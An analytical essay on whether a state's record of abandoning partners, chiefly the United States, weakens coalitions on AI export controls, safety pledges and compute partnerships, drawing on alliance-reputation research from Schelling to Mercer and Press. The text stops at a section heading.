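# Does a state's record of abandoning partners undermine its AI safety coalitions?

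## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Governments rarely try to steer advanced artificial intelligence (AI) alone. They agree to keep chips and chipmaking machines from the same buyers, sign joint statements on safe development, or let companies from another country supply the data centres that their own AI industries will run on. The United States leads most of these efforts. It has also withdrawn support from partners who were counting on it, including South Vietnam in the 1970s and the Afghan government in 2021. Scholars of international relations have argued for decades over whether such conduct harms a state's relations with its other partners, and the question now matters in practice for cooperation on AI.

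A government that has watched Washington abandon another partner has reason to hesitate before making commitments that depend on American conduct. It might be asked to forbid its own firms to sell profitable machines to China, in return for an American promise to hold American firms to the same rule. It might also be asked to slow its own developers under a safety pledge, or to invest heavily in data centres that need American chips and licences. In each case it gives something up now in return for conduct it can only hope for later.

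The early history of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, shows that the answer is not obvious. Eleven states signed its founding declaration in December 2025, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026). ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* called partners' confidence that the United States would stay the course "understandably low". Yet by June 2026 the group had grown to 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, as Bean reports in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. That same month, Washington cut off foreign nationals' access to the models of the American company Anthropic. Either the partners thought the American record was irrelevant, or the initiative required too little of them for trust to matter.

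### Credibility, reputation and reliability

Credibility is how likely others think a state is to carry out a promise or a threat. It applies to a particular commitment at a given time. For example, few people would doubt an American promise to keep buying from the Taiwanese factories that make the best AI chips, even if Washington had broken other promises that year.

Reputation is a belief about a state's lasting character, which observers infer from its past conduct and use to predict what it will do next. A government with a reputation for breaking trade deals can still make a credible promise where its interest is plain, and so can a newly independent state with no record. In their research review *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014) recommend asking what a reputation is for, who holds the belief and whom it is about. By that test, the claim that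 "the United States has a reputation for abandoning its partners" is incomplete. Japanese officials may trust Washington on defence and distrust it on tariffs, while officials in Abu Dhabi may do the reverse. If the belief is about one president and not the country, an election can erase it.

Scholars have mainly studied reputation for resolve, meaning a reputation for not backing down in a dispute, rather than reputation for reliability toward partners, which matters more here. Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2020), in *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, criticise the field for neglecting other kinds of reputation. A state known for resolve can still be an unreliable supplier, so findings about crises and wars may not fully apply to chip contracts.

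Reliability is the expectation that a state will act as a given partner needs. It can differ from loyalty, as Henry (2020) argues in *What Allies Want*, using the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55. The People's Republic of China had attacked an offshore island held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan. American officials worried that failing to back the Nationalists would make the United States look disloyal. Other allies, including Britain, feared a war with China and wanted Washington to press the Nationalists to withdraw. Standing by the Nationalists to the end would have made the United States seem less reliable to these other allies. Simón (2021) points out in *Article Review 1063* that the American treaty with Taiwan was deliberately vague about whether it covered the disputed islands, so the case is not a clear test of loyalty to an ally. The distinction still holds, because what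 the other allies asked for is not in doubt.

### Abandonment and entrapment

The terms for what partners fear come from the political scientist Glenn Snyder. In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), he described allies as caught between the fear of abandonment and the fear of entrapment, two ideas he credited to Michael Mandelbaum.

Snyder, discussing the years before 1914, used "abandonment" narrowly to mean reneging on a specific alliance obligation. Peh, Park and Paik (2026), in *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma*, also count withholding support. AI coalitions contain few binding obligations, so the narrow sense would exclude almost every case. The useful sense is a state's failure to give a partner the support it promised or led the partner to expect. A supplier that cancels chip licences after its partner has built the data centre has abandoned that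 partner, even if no treaty forbade the cancellation.

Entrapment is the opposite hazard, in which a partner draws a state into a conflict or a cost that it does not want. Schake, Edelstein and colleagues (2021) recall in *Book Review Roundtable* that when an American envoy assured the West German chancellor Konrad Adenauer that the United States would go as far as nuclear war to defend Berlin, Adenauer was appalled and cried "Not for Berlin!" In a milder, commercial form of entrapment, a toolmaking country that joins American controls may lose Chinese customers, and perhaps suffer Chinese retaliation, over a rivalry mainly between Washington and Beijing.

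Snyder called this a dilemma because reducing either fear, of abandonment or of entrapment, increases the other. Firm support reassures an ally but may embolden it, and it closes off the supporter's other options. Keeping a distance preserves those options but gives the ally a reason to look for other partners. Peh and colleagues explain that weaker allies usually fear abandonment more because they depend more on the alliance, but they also fear entrapment because they have little control over what the stronger ally does. The stronger ally can refuse to be drawn into a conflict. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that scholars have found no case in which an ally, emboldened by an American commitment, trapped the United States in a war.

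A government deciding whether to copy American chip controls faces the same dilemma. If it copies all of them, it keeps Washington's favour but has fewer other suppliers and customers to fall back on. If it doesn't, Washington may put other countries first. A partner may therefore leave a coalition because Washington is asking for too much, so its departure does not prove that it feared abandonment.

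### Why governments need partners in AI

Training an advanced AI model takes large numbers of specialised chips, and a handful of countries control the steps in making them. Maremonti (2026), in *Stress-Testing EU-Taiwan Semiconductor Supply Chains*, puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge chip manufacturing above 90 per cent, including virtually all the advanced processors for AI training. The Taiwanese factories depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only the Dutch firm ASML builds these machines, which cost up to 250 million dollars each, and it relies on German suppliers for the optics and for laser parts.

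American and Japanese firms dominate much of the remaining equipment. Lin, in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, gives market shares from about 2021, which are dated but show the pattern:

| Input | Leading suppliers |
|---|---|
| Software for designing chips | United States, 96% |
| Plasma deposition tools, which lay thin films on the silicon | United States, 91% |
| Tools that coat wafers with light-sensitive material | Japan, 96% |
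| Dielectric etching tools, which carve insulating layers | Japan, 60%; United States, 36% |

How badly Washington needs its partners depends on the type of chipmaking tool. It could cut a buyer off from most plasma deposition tools by itself. If it banned exports of etching tools without its partners, the buyer could turn to Tokyo Electron, the Japanese firm that already held the larger share, and the main losers would be American exporters. Without the Netherlands, it could not directly control sales of the most advanced lithography machines.

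The same difficulty is more severe for limits on AI itself. Developers in any country with enough chips can train a dangerous model, and the harm it causes, such as a large cyberattack, can cross borders. A government that restrains only its own developers bears the burden of doing so but gains little safety if developers elsewhere carry on. Its willingness to act therefore depends partly on whether it believes other governments will act too.

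### Three kinds of coalition

An export-control coalition is a group of states that restrict sales of the same technology to the same targets. The Netherlands and Japan, for example, both restrict exports of extreme ultraviolet machines and some of the older machines one step below them. Each member gives up sales and relies on the others not to make those sales instead.

A safety pledge is a public commitment on safe AI development, usually without legal force, such as the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023. Signing requires little sacrifice. Trust starts to matter when a signatory has to delay a product or let outsiders test its developers' systems while its competitors may be doing neither.

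In a compute partnership, one state or its firms supply another with AI chips, data centres or cloud capacity. The United States has such ties with the United Arab Emirates, whose delegation to the June 2026 Pax Silica summit included the technology companies G42, Core42 and MGX, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026). The buyer is exposed because it cannot move its buildings and power lines if the supplier stops sending chips.

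Several of these groupings serve commercial or strategic rivalry more than safety. The Atlantic Council describes Pax Silica as an attempt to build a coalition that can compete with China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers in India saw it as a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that nearly three dozen countries at the June summit signed a statement favouring pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) adds that the signatories agreed to expand access to AI computing power. A partner that abandoned that statement would embarrass Washington but would not obviously make AI more dangerous. Export controls are arguably more relevant to safety because they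 affect who can train the most capable models, though governments also adopt them for military and economic reasons.

### What "undermine" means

To undermine a coalition is to make it achieve less than it would have achieved otherwise. Four changes would be visible from outside:

- Members leave.
- Candidates stay out.
- Commitments become shallower: members bind themselves to do less, whatever their number.
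- Partners demand payment in advance, such as chips, investment or tariff relief before they restrict anything themselves.

Departures and refusals are the easiest signs of damage to count, and by that measure Pax Silica looks healthy. But it is easy to join. Bean lists among the criticisms of the initiative that it is non-binding and unfocused, and finds few tangible results so far. Governments that distrust a partner can still sign a document like that, so the depth of a coalition is a better place to look for damage. Some evidence from military alliances suggests that distrust reduces depth. In a doctoral dissertation, Leppo surveyed South Korean citizens and found that an unreliable partner lowered their trust in the agreement and made them prefer a shallower alliance with less military integration, though a survey of citizens cannot show what their government would do.

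Demands for advance payment are harder to interpret, because every government bargains. Bean urges Washington to raise Pax Silica's credibility with investment announcements, purchase agreements for minerals and money from Congress. Partners might want those things even from the most dependable state. Such demands indicate distrust only when a partner asks for more, or asks earlier, than it would of a supplier with a better record. The same caution applies to all four signs. Lost sales or a new government can also shrink a coalition, so the timing of a change and the reasons officials give for it are stronger evidence than the change alone.

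### The argument in four steps

The claim that a record of abandonment undermines AI coalitions is a chain, and each link can fail separately.

1. **Partners infer unreliability from an abandonment.** Those who hold reputation theory, the view that past reliability changes how credible a state's present promises are, expect them to. Those who hold current-interest theory think present interests and power decide the matter, with past conduct adding little. Onlookers may also conclude that the abandoned partner was a special case, or feel relieved that a dangerous commitment has ended.

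2. **The inference carries over to AI.** A government would have to reason from, say, a military withdrawal to the future of a chip licence. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, found that backing down in one dispute made later challenges more likely, even from states that had only watched, but they also found signs that the effect weakens between issue areas. An abandonment within AI, such as a sudden cut in access to models, needs no such leap.

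3. **The coalition depends on that trust.** The degree varies a great deal. A buyer of foreign computing power stakes years of investment on the supplier's good faith, while the signatory of a vague statement stakes almost nothing. Where Washington controls a technology nearly alone, partners may comply because they have no alternative, and trust hardly enters into it.

4. **Lost trust leads to hedging that weakens the coalition.** Hedging means keeping a second option, such as a rival or home-grown supplier, in case the main partner fails. It need not do the coalition any harm. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records that the EU signed shortly after the Commission had adopted a package on technological sovereignty, including a second Chips Act to strengthen its own supply. The declaration, in the text on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign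 Affairs, even commends "reducing excessive dependencies". European chip factories would make the EU less vulnerable to Washington and could also make the whole group's supply more secure. A partner that hedged by buying from China would do more damage, because a buyer that needs Chinese chips has a reason to oppose the next round of controls.

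## The argument that past conduct shapes credibility

Reputation theory took its classic form in the Cold War. The economist Thomas Schelling began "The Art of Commitment," a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), by noting that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt they would defend France. A promise to defend another country's territory is harder to believe than a promise to defend one's own, because the government that made it may decide, once the danger arrives, that the territory is not worth a war.

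Schelling thought that governments close part of this gap by making their commitments depend on one another. The United States in effect told the Soviet Union that it had to react in one place because Soviet leaders would otherwise not believe that it would react elsewhere. He explained the American commitment to Berlin this way, since giving up the city under pressure would have cost Washington its reputation in Moscow and weakened its promises in other places. As an extreme example, he imagined the United States letting the Soviets have California. They would then have every reason to expect Texas, and if the Americans fought for Texas, the Soviets "could sue for breach of promise".

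Schelling's claim was narrower than the one people now make about coalitions. He cared most about what adversaries believed. It would be bad, he wrote, for Europeans, Latin Americans or Asians to think Americans immoral or cowardly, but far worse to lose reputation with the Soviet leadership. He also didn't think a state could make all its commitments as credible as its commitment to defend a place like California. He doubted that Washington could identify itself with Pakistan as it did with Britain, however many treaties it signed. Present interests also mattered a good deal in his account. He expected most of the American commitment to Europe to survive even if the NATO treaty lapsed, because the United States could not let West Germany be overrun.

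He nevertheless valued reputation very highly. In *What American Credibility Myth?*, published in War on the Rocks, the political scientists Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo recall his judgment that the Korean War, which killed 30,000 Americans, was "undoubtedly worth it" for its effect on Soviet expectations. They think reputation matters, but they consider a death toll of that size far too high for a country that no longer faces a comparable adversary.

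### From one broken promise to the next partner

According to this argument, a state's partners cannot directly observe how it will treat them once a promise becomes hard to keep. But they know that some states honour such promises more often than others, whether because of their institutions, their domestic politics or how much their leaders value being trusted. A past abandonment is therefore evidence that a state is less likely to keep its promises.

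A worked example shows how strong the inference can be. Call any occasion on which keeping a promise is costly a test. Suppose that a reliable state abandons its partner in 5 per cent of tests and an unreliable state does so in 40 per cent, and that an observer starts out 80 per cent sure that the state in question is reliable. The observer's estimate of the chance of abandonment at the next test is

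0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.12, or 12 per cent.

The state then abandons its partner. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, takes the part of that 12 per cent that came from the possibility of a reliable state and divides it by the whole:

0.04 ÷ 0.12 = 0.33.

The observer is now 33 per cent sure that the state is reliable, so the estimated chance of abandonment at the next test rises to 0.33 × 0.05 + 0.67 × 0.40, or 28 per cent. The same arithmetic gives the other rows below.

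| What the observer has seen | Belief that the state is reliable | Expected chance of abandonment at the next test |
|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 80% | 12% |
| One kept promise | 86% | 10% |
| One abandonment | 33% | 28% |
| One abandonment, then five kept promises | 83% | 11% |
| Two abandonments | 6% | 38% |

Trust falls faster than it grows. A kept promise raises an observer's estimate of a state's reliability by only two points, because unreliable states keep most of their promises too. One abandonment lowers it by sixteen, and the state must then keep five promises in a row to recover. A long good record limits the damage, however. An observer who was 98 per cent sure of a state's reliability would still be 86 per cent sure after one abandonment. Reputation theory therefore does not predict that a single lapse ruins the credibility of a state with decades of kept promises.

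The effect of a rise from 12 to 28 per cent depends on what the observer has at stake. A government that would invest in data centres only if the risk stayed under 20 per cent will now hold back or ask for protection first.

The result depends entirely on the gap between 5 and 40 per cent. An observer who believed that all states abandon partners equally often, whenever it suits them, would learn nothing from an abandonment and would stay at 80 per cent. Jonathan Mercer, Daryl Press and Ted Hopf, the best-known sceptics, found little sign that leaders judge opponents by their past conduct.

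Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reply in *Revisiting Reputation* that past conduct should not be set against present interests, because observers use a state's past conduct to estimate its interests. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, reasoned that Britain had negotiated instead of using force ever since the Suez crisis of 1956, and had recently abandoned 600,000 British subjects in Rhodesia. Once the crisis began, Argentine officials repeated only that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight for them. A historian who read only the records of the crisis would therefore find officials discussing Britain's interests but not its past conduct.

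The example also counts against relying on reputation, since Britain did fight. Costa Méndez had treated the Falklands as one more colony, but the British did not see them that way. Observers can base their decisions on a belief about a state's character that is wrong in the case at hand.

### Whether treaty-breakers find fewer allies

Most of the statistical evidence on reliability comes from military alliances, because treaties record what each member promised and researchers can check whether members kept their promises. Many scholars use the Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions dataset, which lists the terms of alliance treaties since 1815.

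Gibler (2008), in *The Costs of Reneging*, examined occasions when states had the opportunity to uphold earlier alliance commitments, and the alliances and conflicts that followed. Governments whose leaders had broken an agreement were less likely to gain new alliances while those leaders were in office, and their record also affected the disputes they became involved in. Crescenzi, Kathman and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation*, reached a similar conclusion from a formal model in which governments seeking partners weigh a candidate's record alongside their own immediate strategic needs. When the researchers compared measures of each state's alliance history with later treaties, states that had upheld their commitments were significantly more likely to join new alliances.

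Kimball and Alatassi (2009), in *Previous commitments & future promises*, tested Gibler's conclusion with a much simpler method and got the opposite result. They took 60 states whose alliances had ended before 1950 and checked whether each formed another after 1949. Of the 18 states that had violated a treaty, 17 formed another alliance (94 per cent), compared with 31 of the 42 that had not (74 per cent). In these figures, breaking a treaty does not appear to hinder a state from forming new alliances.

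The comparison is weaker than it appears. Kimball and Alatassi reasoned that if Gibler were right, almost no violators would have later alliances, but Gibler had claimed only that violation makes a new alliance less likely. A yes-or-no count over half a century would miss a ten-year delay or worse terms. Kimball and Alatassi also note that powerful states break more treaties than weak ones, and powerful states are attractive allies whatever they have done. Their result does rule out the crude version of reputation theory, in which a state that betrays one partner never finds another.

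The circumstances of a violation explain part of the disagreement. LeVeck and Narang (2017), in *How International Reputation Matters*, argued that governments learn a good deal from a broken treaty when few other states are breaking theirs at the same time, but little when many are. In the worked example, suppose that a general crisis raises the abandonment rate to 30 per cent for reliable states and 45 per cent for unreliable ones. One abandonment then lowers the observer's confidence that the state is reliable only from 80 to 73 per cent, because even a reliable state might well have done the same.

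In *How International Reputation Matters*, LeVeck and Narang turned the idea into an unreliability score that gives a violation more weight when few other states in the region were breaking treaties. Malta scores 81 for its single violation, in 1987, while six east European states score 9 each for their single violations in 1949, when the Soviet bloc turned on Yugoslavia. Across 4,794 yearly observations of individual states, a higher score went with a significantly lower chance of gaining an alliance in every version of the main analysis. A plain count of violations was a much weaker predictor, and its effect disappeared once LeVeck and Narang accounted for the time since a state's last new alliance.

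The published coefficient implies that a score like Malta's roughly halves the odds of gaining an alliance in a given year, while a score of 9 lowers them by less than a tenth. These figures are rough because the coefficient is rounded to two decimal places. A state's chance of a new alliance drops right after a violation, then climbs for about fifteen years.

The United States has one violation on their list, dated 1980 and scored at 11, which is probably the end of its defence treaty with Taiwan. The fall of South Vietnam does not appear because the list covers only breaches of alliance treaties. These studies therefore test only abandonment that breaks such a treaty.

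*The Shadow of the Past* (2012), by Gregory Miller, examines how reputations for reliability affected the great powers' alliances before 1914, from Britain's retreat from isolation around 1900 through the two Moroccan crises and the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09. States known for reliability found it easier to attract other reliable allies and had more freedom within their alliances. States whose reputation declined tended to keep their existing allies. If the same holds for AI, the damage from abandoning a partner would appear in who joins next and on what terms.

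### Lenders and challengers

Sovereign debt offers a cleaner test in one respect, because lenders' doubts show up in the interest rates they charge. In *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), a study of three centuries of lending to governments, Michael Tomz argued that investors judge a borrower's conduct in light of its circumstances, much as governments do in LeVeck and Narang's account. Investors learn little from a default during a depression, but they see a government that defaults in good times as a bad risk, and they think better of one that keeps paying through a slump. Borrowers with no record paid higher rates at first and lower ones as they built up a history of repayment.

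Findings about lenders are good evidence that outsiders draw conclusions from a state's record, but they are a poor guide to how many partners a dominant supplier will lose. An investor who distrusts one government can lend to dozens of others, while a buyer of advanced AI chips has very few other suppliers.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo studied the adversaries Schelling had in mind, using records of 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001, from threats to open fighting, to see which countries other states chose to challenge. They counted a country as having backed down if it gave way in a dispute without using force, and reduced the weight of that record by a tenth each year. A country that had backed down in the previous year was more than two and a half times as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not done so in ten years. The risk was still more than double after they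 allowed for some countries getting into more disputes than others. Countries with a record of fighting and winning were less likely to be challenged.

A country that had given way still faced about a 60 per cent higher risk of a challenge from states other than the one it had given way to. The effect was about the same whether or not the leader who had backed down was still in power, but it depended heavily on the subject of the dispute. A country that had given way over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge. Concessions on other matters had a far smaller effect on territorial disputes, and that effect fell just short of statistical significance.

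These findings concern resolve, not reliability. But if governments reason about supply the way they reason about territory, a future buyer would learn much more from a cancelled chip contract than from a military withdrawal.

### When distrust changes the agreement

A government that doubts a potential partner has a choice besides refusing. It can sign and write the doubt into the text. Mattes (2012), in *Reputation, Symmetry, and Alliance Design*, studied bilateral alliances formed between 1919 and 2001 and expected prospective members with a history of violation to end up with more demanding treaties. She looked for three safeguards:

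- greater precision about when the obligations apply, which leaves less room for excuses;
- issue linkage, meaning that the treaty ties the military promise to something else, such as trade, so that breaking it costs more;
- stronger institutions, such as permanent joint bodies, through which each side can watch and influence the other.

All three are burdensome, so states should accept them only when they are worried and able to insist. Mattes expected both conditions to hold in alliances between states of similar power, where each side relies on the other. In an unequal alliance, the stronger state may see no need for safeguards, while the weaker one worries but cannot force the stronger to accept them. Her results generally supported her expectations for both kinds of alliance.

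Most AI coalitions have one much stronger member, and the finding implies that the weaker members should have the most reason to want safeguards and the least chance of getting them. Kimball and Alatassi summarise Leeds's work on wartime alliances as showing that major powers are likely to break their promises to minor powers, while minor powers usually honour theirs. A loose text with no enforcement, like the Pax Silica declaration, may therefore be the most that its weaker signatories could get.

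Overall power is only a rough guide here, though. The Netherlands is much less powerful than the United States, but the two need each other on advanced lithography, and Mattes found safeguards under that condition. Dutch negotiators should therefore be able to insist on a precise list of restricted machines or on matching American limits. A Gulf state buying American processors has no such leverage over Washington. Together, reputation theory and Mattes's result predict that an American record of abandonment will produce tighter agreements with states that hold chokepoints and vaguer ones with buyers.

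The stronger state could also offer the safeguards voluntarily. Schelling described the commitments behind American alliances as "a process of surrendering and destroying options" that a government might find too tempting in an emergency, and compared it to an army burning the bridge behind it. In a compute partnership, the equivalent might be a law that requires long notice before the government revokes a licence, or a contract that compensates the buyer. Washington would give up some freedom to react quickly, which it values most when a security threat appears without warning, but this may be the smallest concession that would win deep commitments from states with no leverage over it.

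### Whether selection explains the pattern

The most serious objection to the alliance studies is that states choose their partners, what to promise and when to break their word. Any of these choices could create a link between past violations and later alliances, even if no state judged another's character.

A common cause of broken treaties and isolation could make reputation look more important than it is. Kimball and Alatassi report an analysis by Leeds and Savun of what made members of bilateral alliances from 1816 to 1989 more likely to break a treaty opportunistically. A change in a member's military power raised the risk by 152 per cent, a change in its political institutions by 77 per cent and a new alliance with an outsider by 128 per cent. A state whose army has collapsed may both break its treaties and attract few new allies because of the collapse. Its broken promises would then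 be correlated with its isolation without causing it.

Selection can also hide real effects. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that states fulfil their alliance commitments about 75 per cent of the time, and noted that theory predicts roughly this rate. Alliances are burdensome, so leaders mostly form the ones they intend to honour. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, in *Careful Commitments*, add that democratic leaders take care to make promises they expect to keep. A government that deeply distrusts a state may never sign a treaty with it, so a study of existing treaties would miss the effect of that distrust. Likewise, the clearest effect of a bad reputation on AI coalitions may be that some agreements are never proposed.

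Narang and LeVeck observe in *International reputation and alliance portfolios* (2019) that an unreliable ally can leave a state worse off than no ally at all, because governments often cut their own military spending when they can count on an ally's. A country runs the same risk if it neglects its own computing capacity because an American firm has promised to provide computing power. Governments that still sign treaties with doubtful partners must be getting something that outweighs that risk.

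The studies vary widely in how well they deal with selection. Gibler studied alliances rather than crises partly because states that enter a crisis have already assessed each other. An ally's duties are public, and the attack that triggers them usually comes from a third party. This reduces the selection problem but does not remove it, because aggressors prefer targets whose allies look unlikely to help. Crescenzi and colleagues adjust for a state's immediate strategic needs, but only those they could measure. Kimball and Alatassi's count makes no such adjustment.

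LeVeck and Narang have a stronger design. They mainly compare states that broke treaties in hard times with states that broke them in easy times, so a trait that all treaty-breakers share, such as a taste for risky promises, cannot explain the difference. Their finding also held when they restricted the analysis to Europe and when they controlled for the number of alliances in each region. It was less consistent when they accounted for security threats in a smaller sample of 2,217 observations. There, the score kept its effect in two versions of the analysis but not in a third, while a score based on the individual leader's record remained significant. A state that breaks a treaty when nobody else does may also have other problems that deter partners.

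Mattes's results give some reason to think that distrust explains the safeguards in alliances with past violators. If these states were merely in circumstances that call for detailed treaties, the safeguards should appear in unequal alliances as well as equal ones. Instead, they appeared mainly where the worried side had the power to insist on them. However, her sample includes only alliances that states actually formed.

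Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo took the most precautions. They attributed each dispute only to the state that started it, because a humiliated country may start disputes itself. They also compared each pair of countries with itself over time, so that a permanent feature of the relationship, such as a disputed border, could not explain the result. The effect remained with both precautions in place. Surveys of allied publics around the fall of Kabul in 2021 come closer to an experiment, because the respondents' governments did not choose when it happened.

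None of these methods can easily rule out the possibility that a government gives way in a dispute, or fails to help an ally, because it has become weaker at home in a way that foreign officials notice but indexes of national power do not include. Those officials would then be reacting to its present weakness, and its past conduct would predict their behaviour well without having caused it.

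## The argument that present interests and power decide

According to current-interest theory, officials respond to a state's present weakness rather than to what it did years earlier. The theory draws mostly on the work of the sceptics Ted Hopf, Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press, who searched the historical record for the inference that Schelling relied on. They rarely found it and disagree about why.

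### What leaders weighed in a crisis

Press argues in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders believe a threat when the state making it has enough power to carry it out and an important interest in doing so, whether or not it has bluffed before. He tested this claim on the crises before the Second World War and the confrontations over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962. Using declassified documents, including American and British archives for the Cold War cases, he examined the reasons officials gave in each crisis when they estimated whether the other side would act.

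Press (2004), in *The Credibility of Power*, found that German leaders in the 1930s took British and French threats seriously while the military balance favoured the Allies, and dismissed them once it had shifted towards Germany. Britain and France let Germany remilitarise the Rhineland in 1936 and absorb Austria in 1938, and at Munich that September they agreed to give it part of Czechoslovakia. Reputation theory instead predicts that German leaders would have believed them less after each concession.

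The Allies' record and their military position both got worse over those years, so the timing alone cannot show whether German leaders were responding to the record or the military position. Press has to rely on the reasons they gave, and at least one remark fits his argument poorly. In August 1939 Hitler told his generals that "Our enemies are worms", adding that he had seen them at Munich. Hitler evidently thought Munich had taught him something about the Allied leaders, but he also told the generals why Britain and France would struggle to help Poland, so the remark does not refute Press.

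Berlin and Cuba make a cleaner test, because the Soviet Union was building a record of backing down while its nuclear forces were growing. In 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded that Western troops leave West Berlin within six months. He let the deadline pass, then made the demand again in 1961. An American official who judged by the record would have taken each new threat less seriously. But Press found that Soviet climbdowns hardly affected American forecasts of what Moscow would do next, according to a New Republic article on the withdrawal from Afghanistan. The same officials worried constantly about how Moscow would read their own conduct.

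Press claims only that power and interests drive credibility "at least during crises", in a remark quoted by Marquez (2014) in *Daryl Press in "The Atlantic"*. In a crisis, leaders can watch troops mobilise and read fresh messages from the other side. At quieter times a foreign ministry has less current evidence, so history may count for more. Most decisions about AI coalitions are made in quieter times, since a government takes months or years to match another's export controls or plan a data centre.

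In *Peripheral Visions* (1994), Hopf examined what Soviet leaders concluded about the United States from Soviet gains in Vietnam, Angola, Ethiopia, Afghanistan, Iran and Nicaragua, and from Soviet losses in Ghana in 1966, in the Middle East between 1967 and 1980, and in Grenada in 1983. American officials had feared that a defeat in one poor country would persuade Moscow that Washington would also give way where it mattered more. Hopf found from the leaders' statements that they did not draw this conclusion about Europe or East Asia. They were surprised that the United States had sacrificed so much in Vietnam, which was so marginal to its interests.

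Hopf's results were mixed. He titled his chapter on the Middle East "A Boon for Deterrence", though he added that the case showed the theory needed expanding. He also thought the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev's beliefs were so rigid that new information barely changed them. Part of the finding may therefore reflect one closed leadership. A democratic partner, with an opposition party and investors asking questions, might learn from an American failure more readily than Brezhnev did.

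### Blame for character, credit to circumstances

In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Mercer found that when a state backed down, its adversaries did not discount its later threats. He compared deterrence theory and social psychology as explanations of how reputations formed in three crises before the First World War. In 1905–06 Germany challenged France's bid to control Morocco and ended up isolated. In 1908 Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia, and Russia gave way the next spring under German pressure. In 1911 Germany sent a gunboat to the Moroccan port of Agadir and then settled for territory in central Africa. The same governments took part in all three crises, so they could judge one another by their conduct in the earlier ones.

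His explanation rests on a bias that psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. It works in four steps:

1. A government sees another state do something that it either wanted or did not want.
2. It asks why. If it disliked the act, it blames the other state's character. If it liked the act, it credits the circumstances, such as a temporary shortage of troops.
3. Only an explanation by character can produce a reputation. Circumstances change, so an act that they explain is no guide to the next one.
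4. The observer must then use its judgement of character to predict what the other state will do next. It may not, if the next case looks different.

An alliance example comes from Maeda Yuji, writing for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS), in NIDS's *Reputation as a Means of Deterrence and Compellence*. If a great power protects a small ally, the ally may put this down to its own economic value to the protector, and so learns nothing about the protector's character. If the great power fails to protect it, the ally concludes that the protector is weak. The same bias has opposite effects on allies and rivals, because they want opposite things:

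| Who acts | What it does | How the observer explains it | What reputation can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival | Backs down | Circumstances | None |
| A rival | Stands firm | Character | For resolve |
| An ally | Stands by its partner | Circumstances | None |
| An ally | Abandons its partner | Character | For disloyalty |

People often cite Mercer for the view that backing down is harmless, but he argues this about rivals, not allies. Henry compares Mercer's predictions with those of deterrence theory and lists disloyalty as conduct that can earn a state a bad reputation and damage its other alliances. Loyalty doesn't improve a state's reputation, because states, in Mercer's words, "get no credit when they behave properly". The damage from disloyalty is not certain, because allies who blame a state's character do not always expect the same conduct in future.

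Deterrence theorists took a more forgiving view. Henry quotes Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who thought a state could build up "loyalty credit" by repeatedly supporting its allies and draw on it later. Under Bayes' rule, a state can also recover trust, since each kept promise adds a little. If Mercer is right, kept promises add no trust. Even if a supplier that had cut off one partner honoured its contracts for years, its other partners would attribute each delivery to the money it was making.

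Mercer concludes that a state should neither fight to look loyal nor worry about looking disloyal, because allies will discount any display of loyalty. The advice not to fight follows from his theory. The advice not to worry is doubtful, because if good conduct cannot repair a reputation for disloyalty, a state has more reason to avoid acquiring one.

Mercer also used the Korean War to argue that leaders misjudge what allies want. In an article quoted in Appel's *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line* (2013), Mercer recalls that when North Korea attacked in 1950, the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, was certain that his country's credibility was at stake. According to Mercer, French leaders were more worried that American resolve would start a major war over a place of little strategic value. But allied reactions were more mixed. Henry cites Thomas Christensen's finding that European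 allies at first welcomed the American decision to intervene and grew worried later, and adds that many Asian states strongly supported it. Acheson was wrong about some allies, but others did care about American credibility.

Dale Copeland, whose criticism NIDS reports, objected to the mechanism itself, asking why an ally should count as an outsider. People usually attribute their own side's good conduct to character and its failures to circumstances. If a government sees a long-standing ally as part of its own side, it might credit the ally's loyalty and excuse its lapses. A close military ally such as Japan might then judge an American breach of a chip agreement more leniently than a Gulf state that deals with Washington mainly as a customer.

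The other objection is that observers may not always attribute behavior they welcome to circumstances. *Militant Islam and the Futile Fight for Reputation* (2007) examined how militant Islamists saw American and Soviet interventions in the Muslim world from the 1980s on. Its findings challenge Mercer's rule that a welcome retreat cannot create a reputation for irresolution. They still support his advice against fighting for reputation, because firmness did not earn the superpowers a reputation for resolve among the militants. Ideology may decide which explanation an observer prefers. If so, a government hostile to American power could see any American breach of an AI agreement as typical, while a friendly government could see the same breach as an accident.

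### The cult of reputation

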